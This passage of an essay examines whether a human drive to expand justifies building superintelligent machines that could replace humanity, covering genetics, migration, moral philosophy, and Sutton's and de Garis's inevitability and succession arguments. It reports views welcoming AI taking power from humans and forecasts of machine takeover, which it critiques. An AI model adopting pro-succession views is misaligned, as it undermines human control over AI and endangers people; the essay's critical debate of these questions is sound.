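| Japanese, Tokyo | 15% | 79% | 1% | 17% |
| Han Chinese, Beijing | 14% | 82% | 0% | 14% |

In these samples, the combined share falls with distance from Africa. Four samples can't overturn an analysis of more populations, and some peoples of the Americas have high rates of 7R, which runs against the trend. But a gene that drives migration should not be more common in Nigeria than in Japan. Impey contrasts the "largely stationary" populations of Asia, where he says 1% of people have 7R, with South Americans, at 60%, although the ancestors of those Asian populations also migrated from Africa.

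The link between the allele and personality is weaker still. *Association of the Dopamine D4 Receptor (DRD4) Gene and Approach-Related Personality Traits* (Munafò et al., 2008) pooled the published studies of adults from non-psychiatric populations and found no association between the repeats and traits such as novelty seeking. It did find an association for C-521T, a different variant that changes a single DNA letter. If genuine, this association might account for up to 3% of the differences between people in novelty seeking and impulsivity. But there were signs of publication bias, and a new sample of 309 people, chosen from 40,090 for their extreme extraversion scores, did not show the association on its own.

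According to *Dopamine in Sports*, that analysis covered 36 studies of the repeats and 11 of C-521T. An earlier pooled analysis of 20 studies, with 3,907 participants, also found no overall association between the repeats and novelty seeking. Thirteen of the studies pointed towards more novelty seeking in people with longer alleles, and seven towards less. A later review, *Dopaminergic Gene Polymorphisms and Personality Traits in Athletes*, found no sign of the 7R effect in the athletes and students it covered either. It adds that hypotheses about single candidate genes have failed to replicate in large genome-wide samples.

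C-521T is one of the two variants that Matthews and Butler compared with migration distance without finding a relation. A gene for wanderlust would have to be linked to both migration and personality, but each of these candidates appears to be linked to one at most, the repeats to migration and C-521T to personality.

### Which came first

Even if carriers of 7R do seek novelty, they need not have led the migration out of Africa. Matthews and Butler propose that after groups moved rapidly into new habitats, for whatever reason, the members who reacted less to unfamiliar stresses had more surviving children. Schwartz concludes that the genes associated with exploratory behaviour are unlikely to have helped cause the migration, because selection for them came afterwards.

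Impey's dates also imply that the 7R mutation could not have caused the departure from Africa, since he puts the departure at about 50,000 years ago and the mutation at about 40,000. He suggests a feedback loop in which a slightly higher frequency of 7R among migrants makes further migration easier, which raises the frequency further. That could happen, but only if the allele affects behaviour as he says and gives its carriers an advantage.

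Whether it gave them any advantage is in doubt. When a useful mutation spreads quickly, the DNA around it spreads too, before the normal shuffling of chromosomes can break it up. Naka and colleagues looked for such unusually long shared stretches around 7R and found none, so they attribute its frequency in Africans and Europeans to drift. Their simulations suggest that the better of their two tests would usually detect a reproductive advantage of 2.5% but usually miss one of 0.5%, so they have ruled out strong recent selection but not weak selection. In *Molecular Signatures of Natural Selection for Polymorphic Genes*, Taub and Page (2016) reviewed the wider literature and concluded that newer work had not supported the early claims of selection on DRD4. Of the sixteen genome scans they tabulated, only one picked out the gene, among the Biaka, an African people.

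This complicates Schwartz's argument a little. Naka and colleagues also think that 7R is probably older than earlier researchers supposed. If 7R existed before the exodus, and selection had little to do with its spread, Schwartz can't rule it out as a cause just by saying that selection came later. He can still say that nobody has shown that carriers were more likely to leave. Khan notes that modern immigrants to the United States from Europe and Asia do not seem to have the surplus of 7R and 2R that such a theory predicts.

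The evidence for other genes may be stronger. Joan Fibla, of the University of Lleida, and others found that a variant of the gene SIRPB1, which researchers had recently associated with impulsive behaviour, correlates with migration distance across 42 populations. Here too, it is unclear whether the variant or the migration came first. Curiosity could still have a genetic basis even if one gene does not explain it. Khan stresses that much of the variation in human behaviour is heritable, and that the genetic effects seem to be small and spread across the genome.

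A more basic problem is that these studies compare people who have a variant with people who lack it, so they could not detect a drive that everyone inherited equally. At most, they could show that some people have more of the drive than others. Impey says that about one person in five carries 7R. A defender could fairly reply that a band of foragers needs only a few adventurers, but then the drive would belong to the adventurers and the other four in five would have a different nature, which is a poor basis for saying what humanity as a whole longs to do.

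### Why people moved

The spread of *Homo sapiens* over nearly all the world's land is the best-known evidence for an innate drive to expand. Impey says that humans are the only species to migrate over huge distances, across many generations, for reasons "not tied to the availability of resources". He gives no evidence of what those reasons were, and archaeologists can date a camp much more easily than they can discover why its founders came. Even de Garis thought that early migrants were looking for food and territory.

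In WAMC's *Are Humans Evolved To Explore And Expand Into Space?*, Adam Frank, an astrophysicist who believes that people are born explorers, recounts the human journey out of Africa. He follows Impey's book, which dates the departure earlier than Impey's article does. Around 65,000 years ago, no more than a thousand or so people left Africa, probably across the strait between the Horn of Africa and Arabia, which was narrow and shallow because the last ice age had lowered the sea. Within 20,000 to 30,000 years, their descendants had reached Asia, Australia and Europe.

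Even at that rate, each person could have moved very slowly. If the coastal route to Australia was 15,000 kilometres long and took 20,000 years, the frontier advanced about 19 kilometres in a generation of 25 years. Grown children who set up camp a day's walk from their parents, because the nearer hunting grounds were full, would have covered the distance without anyone wanting to explore. A reader commenting at Centauri Dreams makes a similar point with horses, which originated in North America and reached South America, Asia and Africa, though nobody credits them with an urge to explore. He thinks human groups moved only when their habitat was full or depleted. This goes beyond what he can prove, and the sea crossing to Australia looks more deliberate than a change of camp. But we can't tell from the map of human settlement alone whether people moved because of wanderlust or population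 pressure.

It is also hard to see why an innate drive to expand would have taken so long to have an effect. Matthews and Butler date our species to at least 150,000 years ago and its major migrations out of Africa to about 50,000 years ago. Robert Zubrin, founder of the Mars Society, writes that people stagnated in the tropics until some bands went north. The polemical blog Against Mars calls this a folktale and points to Blombos Cave in South Africa, where archaeologists have found engraved ochre and shell beads tens of thousands of years older than Europe's cave art. The blog is right that people in Africa did not stagnate, since they had already spread across the continent. But if the drive was there all along, something else must explain the timing of the migrations. The obvious candidates are climate, population size and tools.

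The settlement of the Pacific raises the same difficulty. Frank, drawing on the journalist David Dobbs, writes that people spread quickly from island to island as long as the next one was in sight. They stopped at the open ocean until migrants from what is now south China brought long sailing canoes with outriggers. Archaeologists also describe a later "long pause" of more than a thousand years between the settlement of Tonga and Samoa and that of the islands farther east. Frank concludes that the wanderlust is in people's hands and imaginations as well as their genes, because they had to build the boats.

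This is reasonable for one case, but it makes the theory hard to test, because expansion counts as evidence of the drive while staying put is explained by a lack of boats. A better test is a society that had the means to expand and stopped anyway, as Ming China did. In the early fifteenth century its admiral Zheng He led large fleets as far as East Africa, and then the court ended the voyages. Readers at Centauri Dreams argued over whether he proves that East Asians have a pioneering spirit or that they lack one. He proves neither, since human nature in China can hardly have changed between the launching of the fleets and their recall.

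The Apollo programme suggests that any human drive to expand is limited. In Scientific American's *Is Space the Place for Earth's Next Evolutionary Leap?*, Scharf imagines somebody in 1968 watching astronauts come home from lunar orbit and expecting a rush to the Moon and then Mars in the 1970s. Instead, the landings ended in 1972. No doubt other needs, or the cost, outweighed the drive, but a drive that they can outweigh does not make expansion inevitable, and it may be no stronger than the wish for a quiet life.

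### Curious children and dispersing life

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that humans are innately curious. Impey describes children as "fearless hypothesis machines" who invent situations in play to test what would happen, and who start exploring their surroundings as soon as they can move. Impey thinks such mental exploration is peculiar to humans, while de Garis finds curiosity in chimpanzees as well. If de Garis is right, the trait is older than our species, which makes it more likely to be innate but less likely to explain why humans spread beyond Africa when chimpanzees did not.

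Impey adds that human children can play like this because adults shelter them for so long. This suggests that curiosity thrives where people are safe, and a child who eagerly explores the kitchen cupboards may still cry when her family moves house.

Scharf's claim is about life in general, although he is sometimes counted among the defenders of an exploratory human nature. In Nautilus' *We're Evolving Beyond This Rock Right Now* (2026), an extract from his book *The Giant Leap*, he uses "Dispersal" for a possible future in which life spreads through the solar system and separates into many new forms. He told Scientific American to set aside the specifics of humans briefly and picture a planet tossing materials, machines and organisms into space. Organisms can disperse without wanting to, as dandelions do, so even if Scharf is right about the direction life is taking, we would still know little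 about what people want. He is also careful about that direction, calling Dispersal "possible if not probable" and saying that regression could happen. Undark's *Book Review* (2025) found his many comparisons with Darwin and evolution a bit forced.

### Five things called expansion

In the argument from striving, curiosity, migration, economic growth, space settlement and the making of new minds are all expressions of one drive. In practice, they can occur separately. For example, a curious astronomer may spend her whole life in one town, and a refugee may cross a continent with no curiosity about the other side.

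The evidence for inborn curiosity is good, though people differ in how curious they are. Humans migrate, and do it well, but hunger, crowding, war and trade can explain much of this migration. No one has isolated an urge to migrate that operates when these causes are absent.

Economic growth is harder to explain by an innate drive than it seems. Scharf notes that in the 1830s there were only a billion people, and that the cumulative energy use of human technology was 25 times less than it is today. Human nature cannot have changed enough in the about eight generations since then to cause such an increase, so the same nature must be compatible with both slow and very fast growth. A wish for more may be part of the explanation, but the studies of migration and novelty seeking did not measure it.

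Very little evidence bears on space settlement. When Impey wrote, about 600 people had been in orbit and twelve had walked on the Moon, but none had gone to stay. The early migrants moved to places with air, water and food. Scharf thinks life on Mars would probably be "pretty dystopian" and prefers artificial habitats with Earth-like gravity, which suggests that even enthusiasts want to live somewhere similar to Earth. Undark contrasts him with the writer Adam Becker, who doubts that people will ever raise families beyond Earth.

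None of this evidence is about making new minds. For nearly all of human history, the only way to make one was to have a child, and people do not usually have children in order to hand over the world to something incomparably more powerful. Curiosity might well lead an engineer to build a thinking machine, since building something is a good way to learn how it works. But a modest machine that she could switch off and examine would satisfy that curiosity at least as well as one that might supersede her. De Garis would answer that the wish to explore and the wish to create something greater are the same striving at different stages. To support that, he would need evidence that the two have a common cause, for instance that people who are keen to travel are also keen to build their own successors. The research on migration and novelty seeking did not test for this.

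## If the drive exists, does it justify acting on it?

If geneticists found that every human has an inborn drive to expand, de Garis would still have to show that the drive gives people a reason to act on it, or at least permission. Schwartz doubts that the drive exists, and adds that it would be fallacious to justify spaceflight by it even if it did. Philosophers have objected to arguments of this kind since at least the eighteenth century, though not always on the same grounds.

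### From "is" to "ought"

In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume complains that every moral system he has met makes the same unexplained shift. The writer first proves that God exists or makes observations about human affairs, using statements about what is or is not the case, then suddenly switches entirely to statements about what people ought or ought not to do. Hume thinks readers hardly notice the change, though it is extremely important. He argues that "ought" introduces a new relation, so a writer who uses it should explain how it could follow from statements that contain no such relation.

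The argument "People strive, so they may build artilects" fails this test. If a Cosmist adds that people may do whatever fulfils an inborn drive, the conclusion follows, because the argument now has a moral premise. Hume's point implies that the Cosmist needs this premise and must give a reason for it, though the premise may still be true. Facts also remain relevant to morality. For example, a cook who accepts that she shouldn't kill her guests has a moral reason not to serve them arsenic, because it is poisonous.

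One of Hume's examples could apply to Moravec's mind children. An oak drops a seed, and the sapling that grows below it eventually overtops and destroys the parent tree. The parent caused the sapling's existence and the sapling caused the parent's destruction, just as when a child murders a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume concludes that guilt is not a relation that reason can discover in the facts. By the same reasoning, the pattern can't establish anyone's innocence, so the oak gives a Cosmist no reason to think that replacing humanity is innocent because offspring replace their parents in the ordinary course of nature.

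Hume bases morality on human nature, tracing it to sentiments that he thinks no nation has ever lacked, and a defender could cite this in reply. But these sentiments are approval and disapproval, and he counts them as moral only when we consider a character in general, without reference to our own interest. An engineer's longing to build an artilect is a different sort of feeling. Hume would ask whether people still approve of the engineer after setting aside what they personally hope to get from the machine.

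### Following nature

In *Nature*, John Stuart Mill asks what people could mean when they tell each other to follow nature. In one sense, nature is everything that happens and the powers that cause it. Human inventions are natural in this sense, since a steam engine works by the expansion of steam and an artilect would work by the physics of its circuits. But a decision not to build the artilect would be just as natural, so the advice can't help anyone choose, because nobody can disobey it. In the other sense, nature is whatever happens without deliberate human action. Ploughing a field goes against nature in this sense, and so would building an artilect.

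Mill also thinks nature in this narrower sense would be an appalling model. It kills every living thing, often after long torture, and a small chemical change in an edible root can starve a million people. If people may do something just because nature does it, they may kill and torture too. Mill argues that if this reasoning doesn't justify everything nature does, it doesn't justify any of it.

The argument from striving appeals to human impulses, which Mill also discusses. Some of his contemporaries held that God would not have planted an impulse in people unless he meant them to act on it. Mill replies that everything people do comes from some impulse, so this reasoning would justify everything. Anyone who approves of only some impulses must be using another standard to choose them. He also claims that nearly every respectable human quality is a victory over instinct. He argues, for example,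 that fear is people's most natural feeling and that courage comes from training. Some of his evidence is dreadful, including the assertion that savages are always liars, but his argument holds if even a few instincts are bad.

Mill admires ambitious projects such as bridges, embankments and lightning rods, and says that people should conquer nature's ways instead of obeying them. That view is closer to Fedorov's than to de Garis's, since Fedorov wanted to defeat a law of nature because it was cruel. A Cosmist could share Mill's wish to improve on nature, but would have to defend artilects by the good they would do.

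"Natural" could also mean normal or healthy, so that a humanity that stopped striving would be ill. In *Naturalistic Ethics*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argues that if health is just the normal state of an organism, it is an open question whether health is good, and he points out that the excellence of Socrates or Shakespeare was not normal. His argument also helps the Cosmists, because if few people long to build artilects, a Terran can't conclude from this that the longing is bad.

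### More evolved and better

Moore's main target in *Naturalistic Ethics* is Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who tried to connect ethics with evolution. Spencer argued that conduct evolves away from fighting and towards industry as growing numbers of people live close together and learn to cooperate. He then claimed that such conduct "gains ethical sanction". Moore replies that Spencer has shown, at most, that cooperation is more evolved, and that he doesn't explain why being more evolved would make it better.

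In summing up *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore uses the term "naturalistic fallacy" for identifying the simple notion of good with some other notion. His test for this is known as the open-question argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) illustrates with pleasure. If "good" meant "pleasant", then asking "this is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as silly as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. The question is sensible, so the words have different meanings. "This would satisfy our drive to expand, but is it good?" is also a sensible question, so by the same test "good" does not mean "satisfies our drive to expand".

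Moore's argument has many critics. One objection is that the concepts of water and H₂O also differ, yet chemists discovered that they refer to the same thing, so goodness might likewise turn out to be a natural property. Moore's defenders answer that "water" means whatever explains how the stuff in lakes and rivers behaves, which chemists could then identify, while the meaning of "good" leaves nothing similar to discover. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have reached no consensus. But even if goodness is a natural property, a Cosmist still has to show that it is the satisfaction of this particular drive, and no one has found evidence for that comparable to what chemists had about water.

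Moore concedes that Spencer often argues instead that more evolved conduct is better because it produces more life, provided that life is pleasant on the whole. But Moore points out that a small amount of intensely pleasant life could contain more pleasure than the greatest possible amount of life that was only just worth living. Someone who cares about pleasure should then prefer the smaller amount, which is awkward for anyone who treats growth as good in itself. Moore's clearest example of the fallacy is Guyau, a French admirer of Spencer whose ideal was the "expansion and intensity of life". We would need to know how the inhabitants of a civilisation that fills ten planets live before calling it an improvement on a civilisation that fills one.

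Moore allows that evolution could in fact have been progress, or that being more evolved might be a reliable sign of being better. But to find out, people would first have to decide on other grounds what is better. He also accepts that the theory of evolution can help us discover what is possible and how to achieve it. Knowing about a drive to expand could be useful in the same way. If people are restless, a planner designing a space colony should know that, whether or not she admires it.

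### Resisting what evolution favours

T. H. Huxley, the biologist who had done most to defend Darwin in public, made a simpler objection in his May 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*. He accepted that moral feelings had evolved, but said that immoral ones had too, and that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." Knowing how both evolved gives nobody a new reason to prefer one to the other.

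Huxley also blames the phrase "survival of the fittest", because "fittest" sounds like "best". Which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he says, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. Artilects that displaced humanity would be fitter than humans in the conditions of the time, but that would not show that they were better.

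Huxley wants people to replace the struggle for existence with self-restraint and help for their fellows, so that as many as possible are fit to survive. He concludes that ethical progress depends on combating the "cosmic process". The Spectator objected that same month that evolution is as much at work in moral laws as in the falcon's beak or the wolf's teeth, and that "combating" must really mean "modifying". That may well be a better word, but if evolution produced both the impulse to tread down competitors and the conscience that restrains it, we can't decide which to obey by asking which one evolved.

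### The same argument with other drives

If having an inborn drive makes it permissible to act on it, the same should be true of drives other than expansion. Aggression is at least as good a candidate for an inborn drive, so the argument would also permit a driver to punch a stranger for taking his parking space. Mill mentions an alleged instinct of destructiveness and another of domination, which is a delight in holding other beings in subjection. He thinks someone who enjoys authority for its own sake is the last person to trust with it. Cosmists can't dismiss domination as unrelated, because one meaning of "expansion" is growth in power.

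Favouritism towards one's own group looks less ugly. Mill thought that sympathy was natural, but that people who simply follow it are selfish on behalf of a few people, delightful to those they like and grossly unjust to everyone else. A hospital manager who saves the last doses of a medicine for patients from her own town is acting on such a feeling. If having a natural drive justifies acting on it, her choice is justified too.

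The urge to protect one's children is among the strongest human drives, and most people think well of it. A mother who believes that artilects might kill her children can act on this drive by stopping anyone from building artilects. If having a drive justifies acting on it, she is justified in stopping the Cosmists, which is the Terran conclusion. De Garis evidently has the same drive, since he has nightmares about what artilects will do to his descendants.

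If the argument only establishes what people *may* do, these results are compatible, just as two wrestlers may each try to throw the other. But then the Cosmist has no grounds for objecting to the Terran who tries to stop him. If the argument establishes what people *should* do, humanity should build artilects and should also prevent anyone from building them, so the argument contradicts itself.

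A Cosmist might rank expansion above our other drives. It probably isn't the strongest, since far more people would run into a burning house for their children than would volunteer for Mars. The Cosmist could instead rank drives by how distinctively human they are, but de Garis finds curiosity in chimpanzees too. Forging banknotes is more distinctively human than curiosity, and nobody thinks that makes forgery good.

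It is more plausible that every drive gives people *some* reason to act on it, which other reasons can outweigh. The angry driver would then have a very small reason to throw the punch and much larger reasons not to. Many philosophers would deny him even the small reason, but the view is at least consistent. If it is right, a drive for expansion gives the Cosmist a reason to build the machines, but not yet a permission or an overriding justification. A reason is anything that counts in favour of an act, however slightly. A permission means that the act would not be wrong. An overriding justification defeats everything on the other side, including the claims of the people whom the act will harm.

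A thirsty hiker has a reason to drink, and she is permitted to drink from her own bottle. But thirst alone doesn't justify taking another hiker's last water in the desert, even though it is innate and much stronger than any wish to explore. Building a machine that could end human life is more like taking the other hiker's water, so the Cosmist needs an overriding justification, and the drive to expand has so far provided at most a reason.

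### The harm of frustrating a desire

One could argue that the drive deserves more weight because people suffer if they cannot act on it. An astronomer whose government forbids her to look through a telescope does seem to lose something important, and that is a reason to leave curious people free to pursue their interests. This argument also supplies the moral premise that Hume asked for, that we should avoid harming people.

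Mill considered a stronger claim, that every natural inclination must have some outlet. He agreed that most inclinations are useful, since otherwise the species would have died out. But he thought education should starve the bad ones by disuse, and he saw no reason to assume that humans could have been made without desires that ought never to be fulfilled. He noted that some people even took the wish to live forever as proof of a life after death, on the assumption that anything people want must be attainable.

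The harm of frustrating the drive also depends on what other outlets people have. Somebody who wants to explore can study the deep sea or the genome, or try to reach Mars, and powerful tools would help with all of these. A ban on superintelligence would close off only one project. It would disappoint people like de Garis, who have spent their lives on artificial brains, and their disappointment counts. But if humanity went extinct, nobody could fulfil any of their plans, so anyone who worries about frustrated desires should worry far more about extinction.

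If the drive really is to pass *every* limit, acting on it will not relieve it as eating relieves hunger. A person who must always go further will be frustrated again at the next obstacle. After the first artilect, the next obstacle to human ambition might be the artilect itself.

### Wanting to be explorers

People have opinions about which of their desires they would like to act on. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt describes an addict who craves a drug but wants some other desire to move him to act. When the craving wins, he feels like a helpless bystander. Another addict is happy with his craving and would restore it if it faded. Frankfurt later wrote about wholeheartedness, which means endorsing a desire without being divided about it.

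A Cosmist can use this to argue that the drive to expand deserves more respect than aggression. Most people are ashamed of their rages once they calm down, but they are glad to be curious and hope their children will be too. This difference answers the example of the angry driver, but it may not answer that of the hospital manager, because many people are proud of putting their own town first. It also does nothing to weaken the Terran mother's case, since on reflection she is unlikely to wish that she cared less about her children.

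Endorsing the drive to expand also doesn't show that the drive is good, which the Cosmist needs to show. The open-question argument applies here as well. We can establish that something is what we "desire to desire", as the Stanford Encyclopedia puts it, and still ask whether it is good. A torturer might wholeheartedly endorse his desire to torture. Frankfurt's distinction helps explain when a desire is a person's own, and that may be a reason for others to let her act on it in her own life. For example, she can volunteer for a dangerous expedition, or use a powerful tool if the danger falls on her.

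Building a replacement for humanity would need the endorsement of far more people, and people reach different conclusions when they reflect on it. Even de Garis is torn between the Cosmist and Terran positions. People would also have to consider everything they were endorsing. Someone who approves of the human urge to explore may reconsider on learning that acting on it in this case could mean an end to human explorers.

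### Developing human capacities

Philosophers in the tradition of Aristotle have a better reply to Mill. They agree that an impulse is not good just because people have it, but they think the facts about human life determine what it is for a human life to go well. Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), begins with plants and animals. An owl that cannot see in the dark is defective, because owls hunt at night. A wolf that eats with the pack but does not join the hunt is defective too. Human beings need to be able to rely on each other's promises, so a person who breaks them whenever it suits him has a defective will, much as the owl has defective eyes.

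Foot is not asking what natural selection has favoured, and she does not think people must do whatever their biology equips them for. She regards being unable to have children as a physical defect, but not choosing to remain childless, because a good human life can include other things. By the same reasoning, curiosity may be part of human goodness without giving anyone a duty to go to Mars, and a gardener who has never wanted to leave her village need not be defective.

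Thomas Hurka's *Perfectionism* (1993) is more demanding. Hurka argues that the best life develops, to a high degree, the properties essential to human beings as living things. He identifies these as our bodily nature and our capacities for theoretical and practical reason. This theory probably helps a defender of expansion most, because scientists and explorers develop their reason by learning difficult things and carrying out complicated plans. It also supports powerful tools, as long as people use them to understand and achieve more than they otherwise could.

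Philip Kitcher criticises this approach in "Essence and Perfection" (1999). If we identify the human essence without relying on any values, as a biologist might, it is unclear why developing it should be good. If we use our values to choose what belongs to the essence, we will get an attractive list, but our values will justify it and human nature will add nothing. A Cosmist who puts curiosity on the list and leaves out aggression is open to this objection. Hurka can reply that people are more certain that knowledge is worth having than they are of any theory of why, and that a theory which unites such judgements gains support from them. That is a respectable argument, but anyone who makes it has started from the value of knowledge and doesn't need the drive to establish it.

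### Can human flourishing recommend human extinction?

Even if Foot or Hurka is right, it is hard to see how either theory could recommend a replacement that left no humans. A honeybee that stings a bear usually dies, but its sting is still a good thing for a bee to have, because the hive survives. People sometimes give their lives for others in a similar way. But the sting is good only because other bees are left to benefit, and none would be left if all bees died by stinging.

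A Cosmist may answer that an achievement can be worth dying for. A climber might decide that one great mountain is worth more to her than thirty quiet years, and building artilects could be a comparable achievement for humanity. The climber, however, gives up her own years for something she does herself. Most people would have no part in building the artilect but would still lose their lives. Hurka's theory gives the Cosmist especially little support, because it requires us to promote the development of all human beings at all times. The builders' achievement would count, but so would every human achievement that extinction prevented.

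If humans only lost control, the result would be less clear, because they could still develop many of their capacities. If the good is rooted in human life, accepting that loss might be justified when the alternative is bad enough. But Hurka counts practical reason among the capacities that people should develop, and the inhabitants of Bernal's zoo, however comfortable, would have no say in the largest decisions about their future.

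Schwartz has a moral argument for exploring space that does not rely on a drive. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, he starts from a duty to ensure that humanity survives and to protect its environment on Earth. He argues that people will eventually need resources from space, defences against asteroids, and somewhere to live when the Sun burns out. A critic may ask whether careful conservation could make Earth's resources last, or whether anyone has duties on a scale of billions of years. But the argument starts with an "ought", and the duty to ensure humanity's survival also forbids building anything that would wipe humanity out.

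The philosopher Holmes Rolston III points out that disasters can be creative. The extinction of the dinosaurs allowed small mammals to flourish, which led to us. This resembles de Garis's story about the bacteria, and it raises the question of whether humans should stand in the way of whatever might come next. Schwartz replies that there are other ways to preserve nature's creative potential, and that the next catastrophe might leave nothing capable of using it. He also objects to treating creatures alive now as a means to some future good that nobody has fully specified, and de Garis cannot specify what artilects would create either.

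## Is building such machines inevitable, and would that excuse it?

In his 2008 paper, de Garis put the argument from human nature under the heading "Human Striving, Cannot be Stopped". If he is right, it makes little sense to ask whether people may build artilects, because they have no choice. But roughly half the people in his own audiences vote against building them. Those people presumably have the same genes for curiosity as everyone else, so the genes alone don't settle what people will choose. His arguments from economic and military momentum better support the prediction that artilects will be built, because they could apply even to people who would rather not build them.

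### Money and armies

The economic argument relies on gradual change. De Garis expects companies to start with useful household robots and make them smarter every year, so no single model has to look like the one that will replace humanity. By the time people seriously ask whether to limit machine intelligence, a limit would ruin many of them.

He thinks the military momentum will be even greater, because he expects China to overtake the United States as the dominant power and the two countries to grow more hostile.

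Both arguments show that stopping would require sacrifices, but not that it would be impossible. Most of the world's cars once ran on leaded petrol, yet governments phased it out after they accepted that it was poisoning children. Admittedly, refiners had another fuel to sell. Armies also have a reason to be cautious, since robot soldiers that might attack their own side would give them little advantage.

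The military argument fits badly with the rest of de Garis's story. He predicts a world government by the middle of the century, before the artilect war, and it would have no foreign rival to fear. His advice that the Terrans strike early also implies that an early strike might succeed. So he seems to believe that people could stop the Cosmists for some time, though with horrifying loss of life.

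### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton's version of the argument does not depend on a boom or an arms race. Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* describes another talk from that year, in Toronto, where Sutton said it was arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones and unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He did not want every system to be free, and named self-driving vehicles as an exception.

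In the autumn of 2025, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

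Sutton argues in four steps that power will inevitably pass to AI or to humans who augment themselves with it, and Patel accepted all four. But this conclusion doesn't establish that machines will supersede humanity, because it would also be true if augmented people stayed in charge.

The first step describes the world fairly, but people can restrain a technology without a single authority over humanity. In 1987, governments that disagreed about much else signed the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The parties that would have to agree to stop superintelligence are those able to build it. These are now a few companies and the governments that have power over them, though there may be more as computing gets cheaper.

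The second step is plausible, especially since Sutton sets no date. He adds that designed minds will differ from children because we will understand how they work and so be able to change them. But this point helps his opponents, because engineers who understood intelligence would have more choice about what to build and what to leave out.

The argument depends most on the third step, a prediction about what people will choose. People can know how to make something and still choose not to. Sutton may think that somebody will always make it if there is no central control, but he needs evidence for this from the history of other technologies, and he does not give Patel any.

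Sutton's last step, that the most intelligent will end up with the power, roughly describes the relation between humans and chimpanzees. It is less obviously true among humans, because ownership, numbers and law also confer power, and the cleverest people often work for somebody else. A superintelligence might be so far ahead that none of these could restrain it. At the Toronto event, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, but humans exterminated the dodo and many other species. Sutton agreed with him that people should move away from thinking in terms of dominance, which is hard to reconcile with the last step of his own argument.

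Sutton also welcomes what he predicts. He told Patel that living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, while designed minds will be able to design others. He considers this the fourth great stage in the history of the universe, after stars, planets and life, and thinks we should be proud of it. In the abstract of a later talk, *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI the inevitable next big step in the universe's development and infers that people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

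Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of AI, makes a similar forecast without drawing that conclusion. According to the University of Toronto, he guessed that machines will take over and that humanity is probably a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence, then added that he hoped he was wrong. Two people can expect the same event and feel differently about it, so Sutton needs a further reason to welcome it. He gave Patel one when he said he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad." Patel replied that a Russian who disliked the tsar in the 1900s should still have asked what kind of change was on offer.

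### What inevitability could excuse

Philosophers have a principle, usually credited to Kant, that "ought" implies "can". Nobody has a duty to prevent earthquakes, because nobody can. If no one could prevent superintelligence, no one would be at fault for failing to prevent it.

Even if such machines are inevitable, that would not by itself excuse the people who build them. An engineer at an AI company may be right that the machine will arrive whatever she does, but she can still resign and take no part in building it. She could answer that somebody worse would take her place. In a case Bernard Williams discussed in 1973, George, a chemist who needs work and opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them. He learns that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. This gives George a serious reason to accept, but the reason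 depends on consequences, so he has to show that his presence would make things better, not just that the work would go on without him.

The excuse also tends to confuse individual inability with collective inability. A single company may be unable to stop the development of superintelligence, although all of them together could. If six people are holding a seventh under water, each can truthfully say that letting go alone would not save the victim. They are still to blame, because they could have let go together.

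The timing of an inevitable outcome can still vary. Everyone dies eventually, but that doesn't excuse a poisoner, and doctors don't consider their work pointless. If machines were bound to supersede humanity, a delay of eighty years would still let most people alive today spend the rest of their lives under human control.

People may also be able to influence how the change happens. Sutton himself says that succession could turn out well or badly, and he told Patel that any change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, a condition he called very important. But a change is voluntary only if people can refuse it, and if humanity can refuse succession, it isn't inevitable. An inevitable succession would therefore not meet Sutton's condition.

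De Garis's two momentum arguments describe a race, which can look like an instinct from outside because everyone keeps building in both cases. But if the others stopped, a builder acting on instinct would carry on, while the choice of a builder in a race would depend on how the builders rank the possible outcomes.

Suppose each company's first choice is to build superintelligence while its rivals hold back, and its last choice is to hold back while they build. Each will then build regardless of what the others do, even if they would all prefer that everyone stop rather than everyone race. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and ending it usually takes a rule with penalties. But suppose the companies believe that even the winner might lose control of the machine. Each would then most like everyone to stop, and builds only because it expects the others to build. Game theorists call this an assurance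 game. A reliable way to check on rivals could be enough to end it, because nobody gains by cheating. The more seriously builders take the danger of their own machines, the closer they are to the second case, and the less they can blame human nature for continuing.

### Technologies that people held back

In 1974, Paul Berg and other molecular biologists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms, because they worried that altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions that matched the danger, but that the riskiest experiments should wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules the next year and relaxed them as the fears faded.

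The Asilomar scientists were intensely curious and had a powerful new tool, yet they waited. They waited only for months, though, and most of them never meant to give the technique up, so Asilomar is a better precedent for shaping a technology than for abandoning it.

Human reproductive cloning comes closer to abandonment. Scottish researchers announced Dolly the sheep in 1997 and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018, yet nobody has credibly shown a cloned baby. Many countries forbid the attempt. But giving up cloning has been a small sacrifice, because few parents want a clone, most cloned embryos fail, and armies would gain nothing from it. Gene editing was a harder test. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the genes of twin girls, despite a widespread consensus that it was too early to try. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and other scientists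 did not rush to copy him. This counts as successful restraint only because one defector could do limited damage, whereas one who built a superintelligence might endanger everyone.

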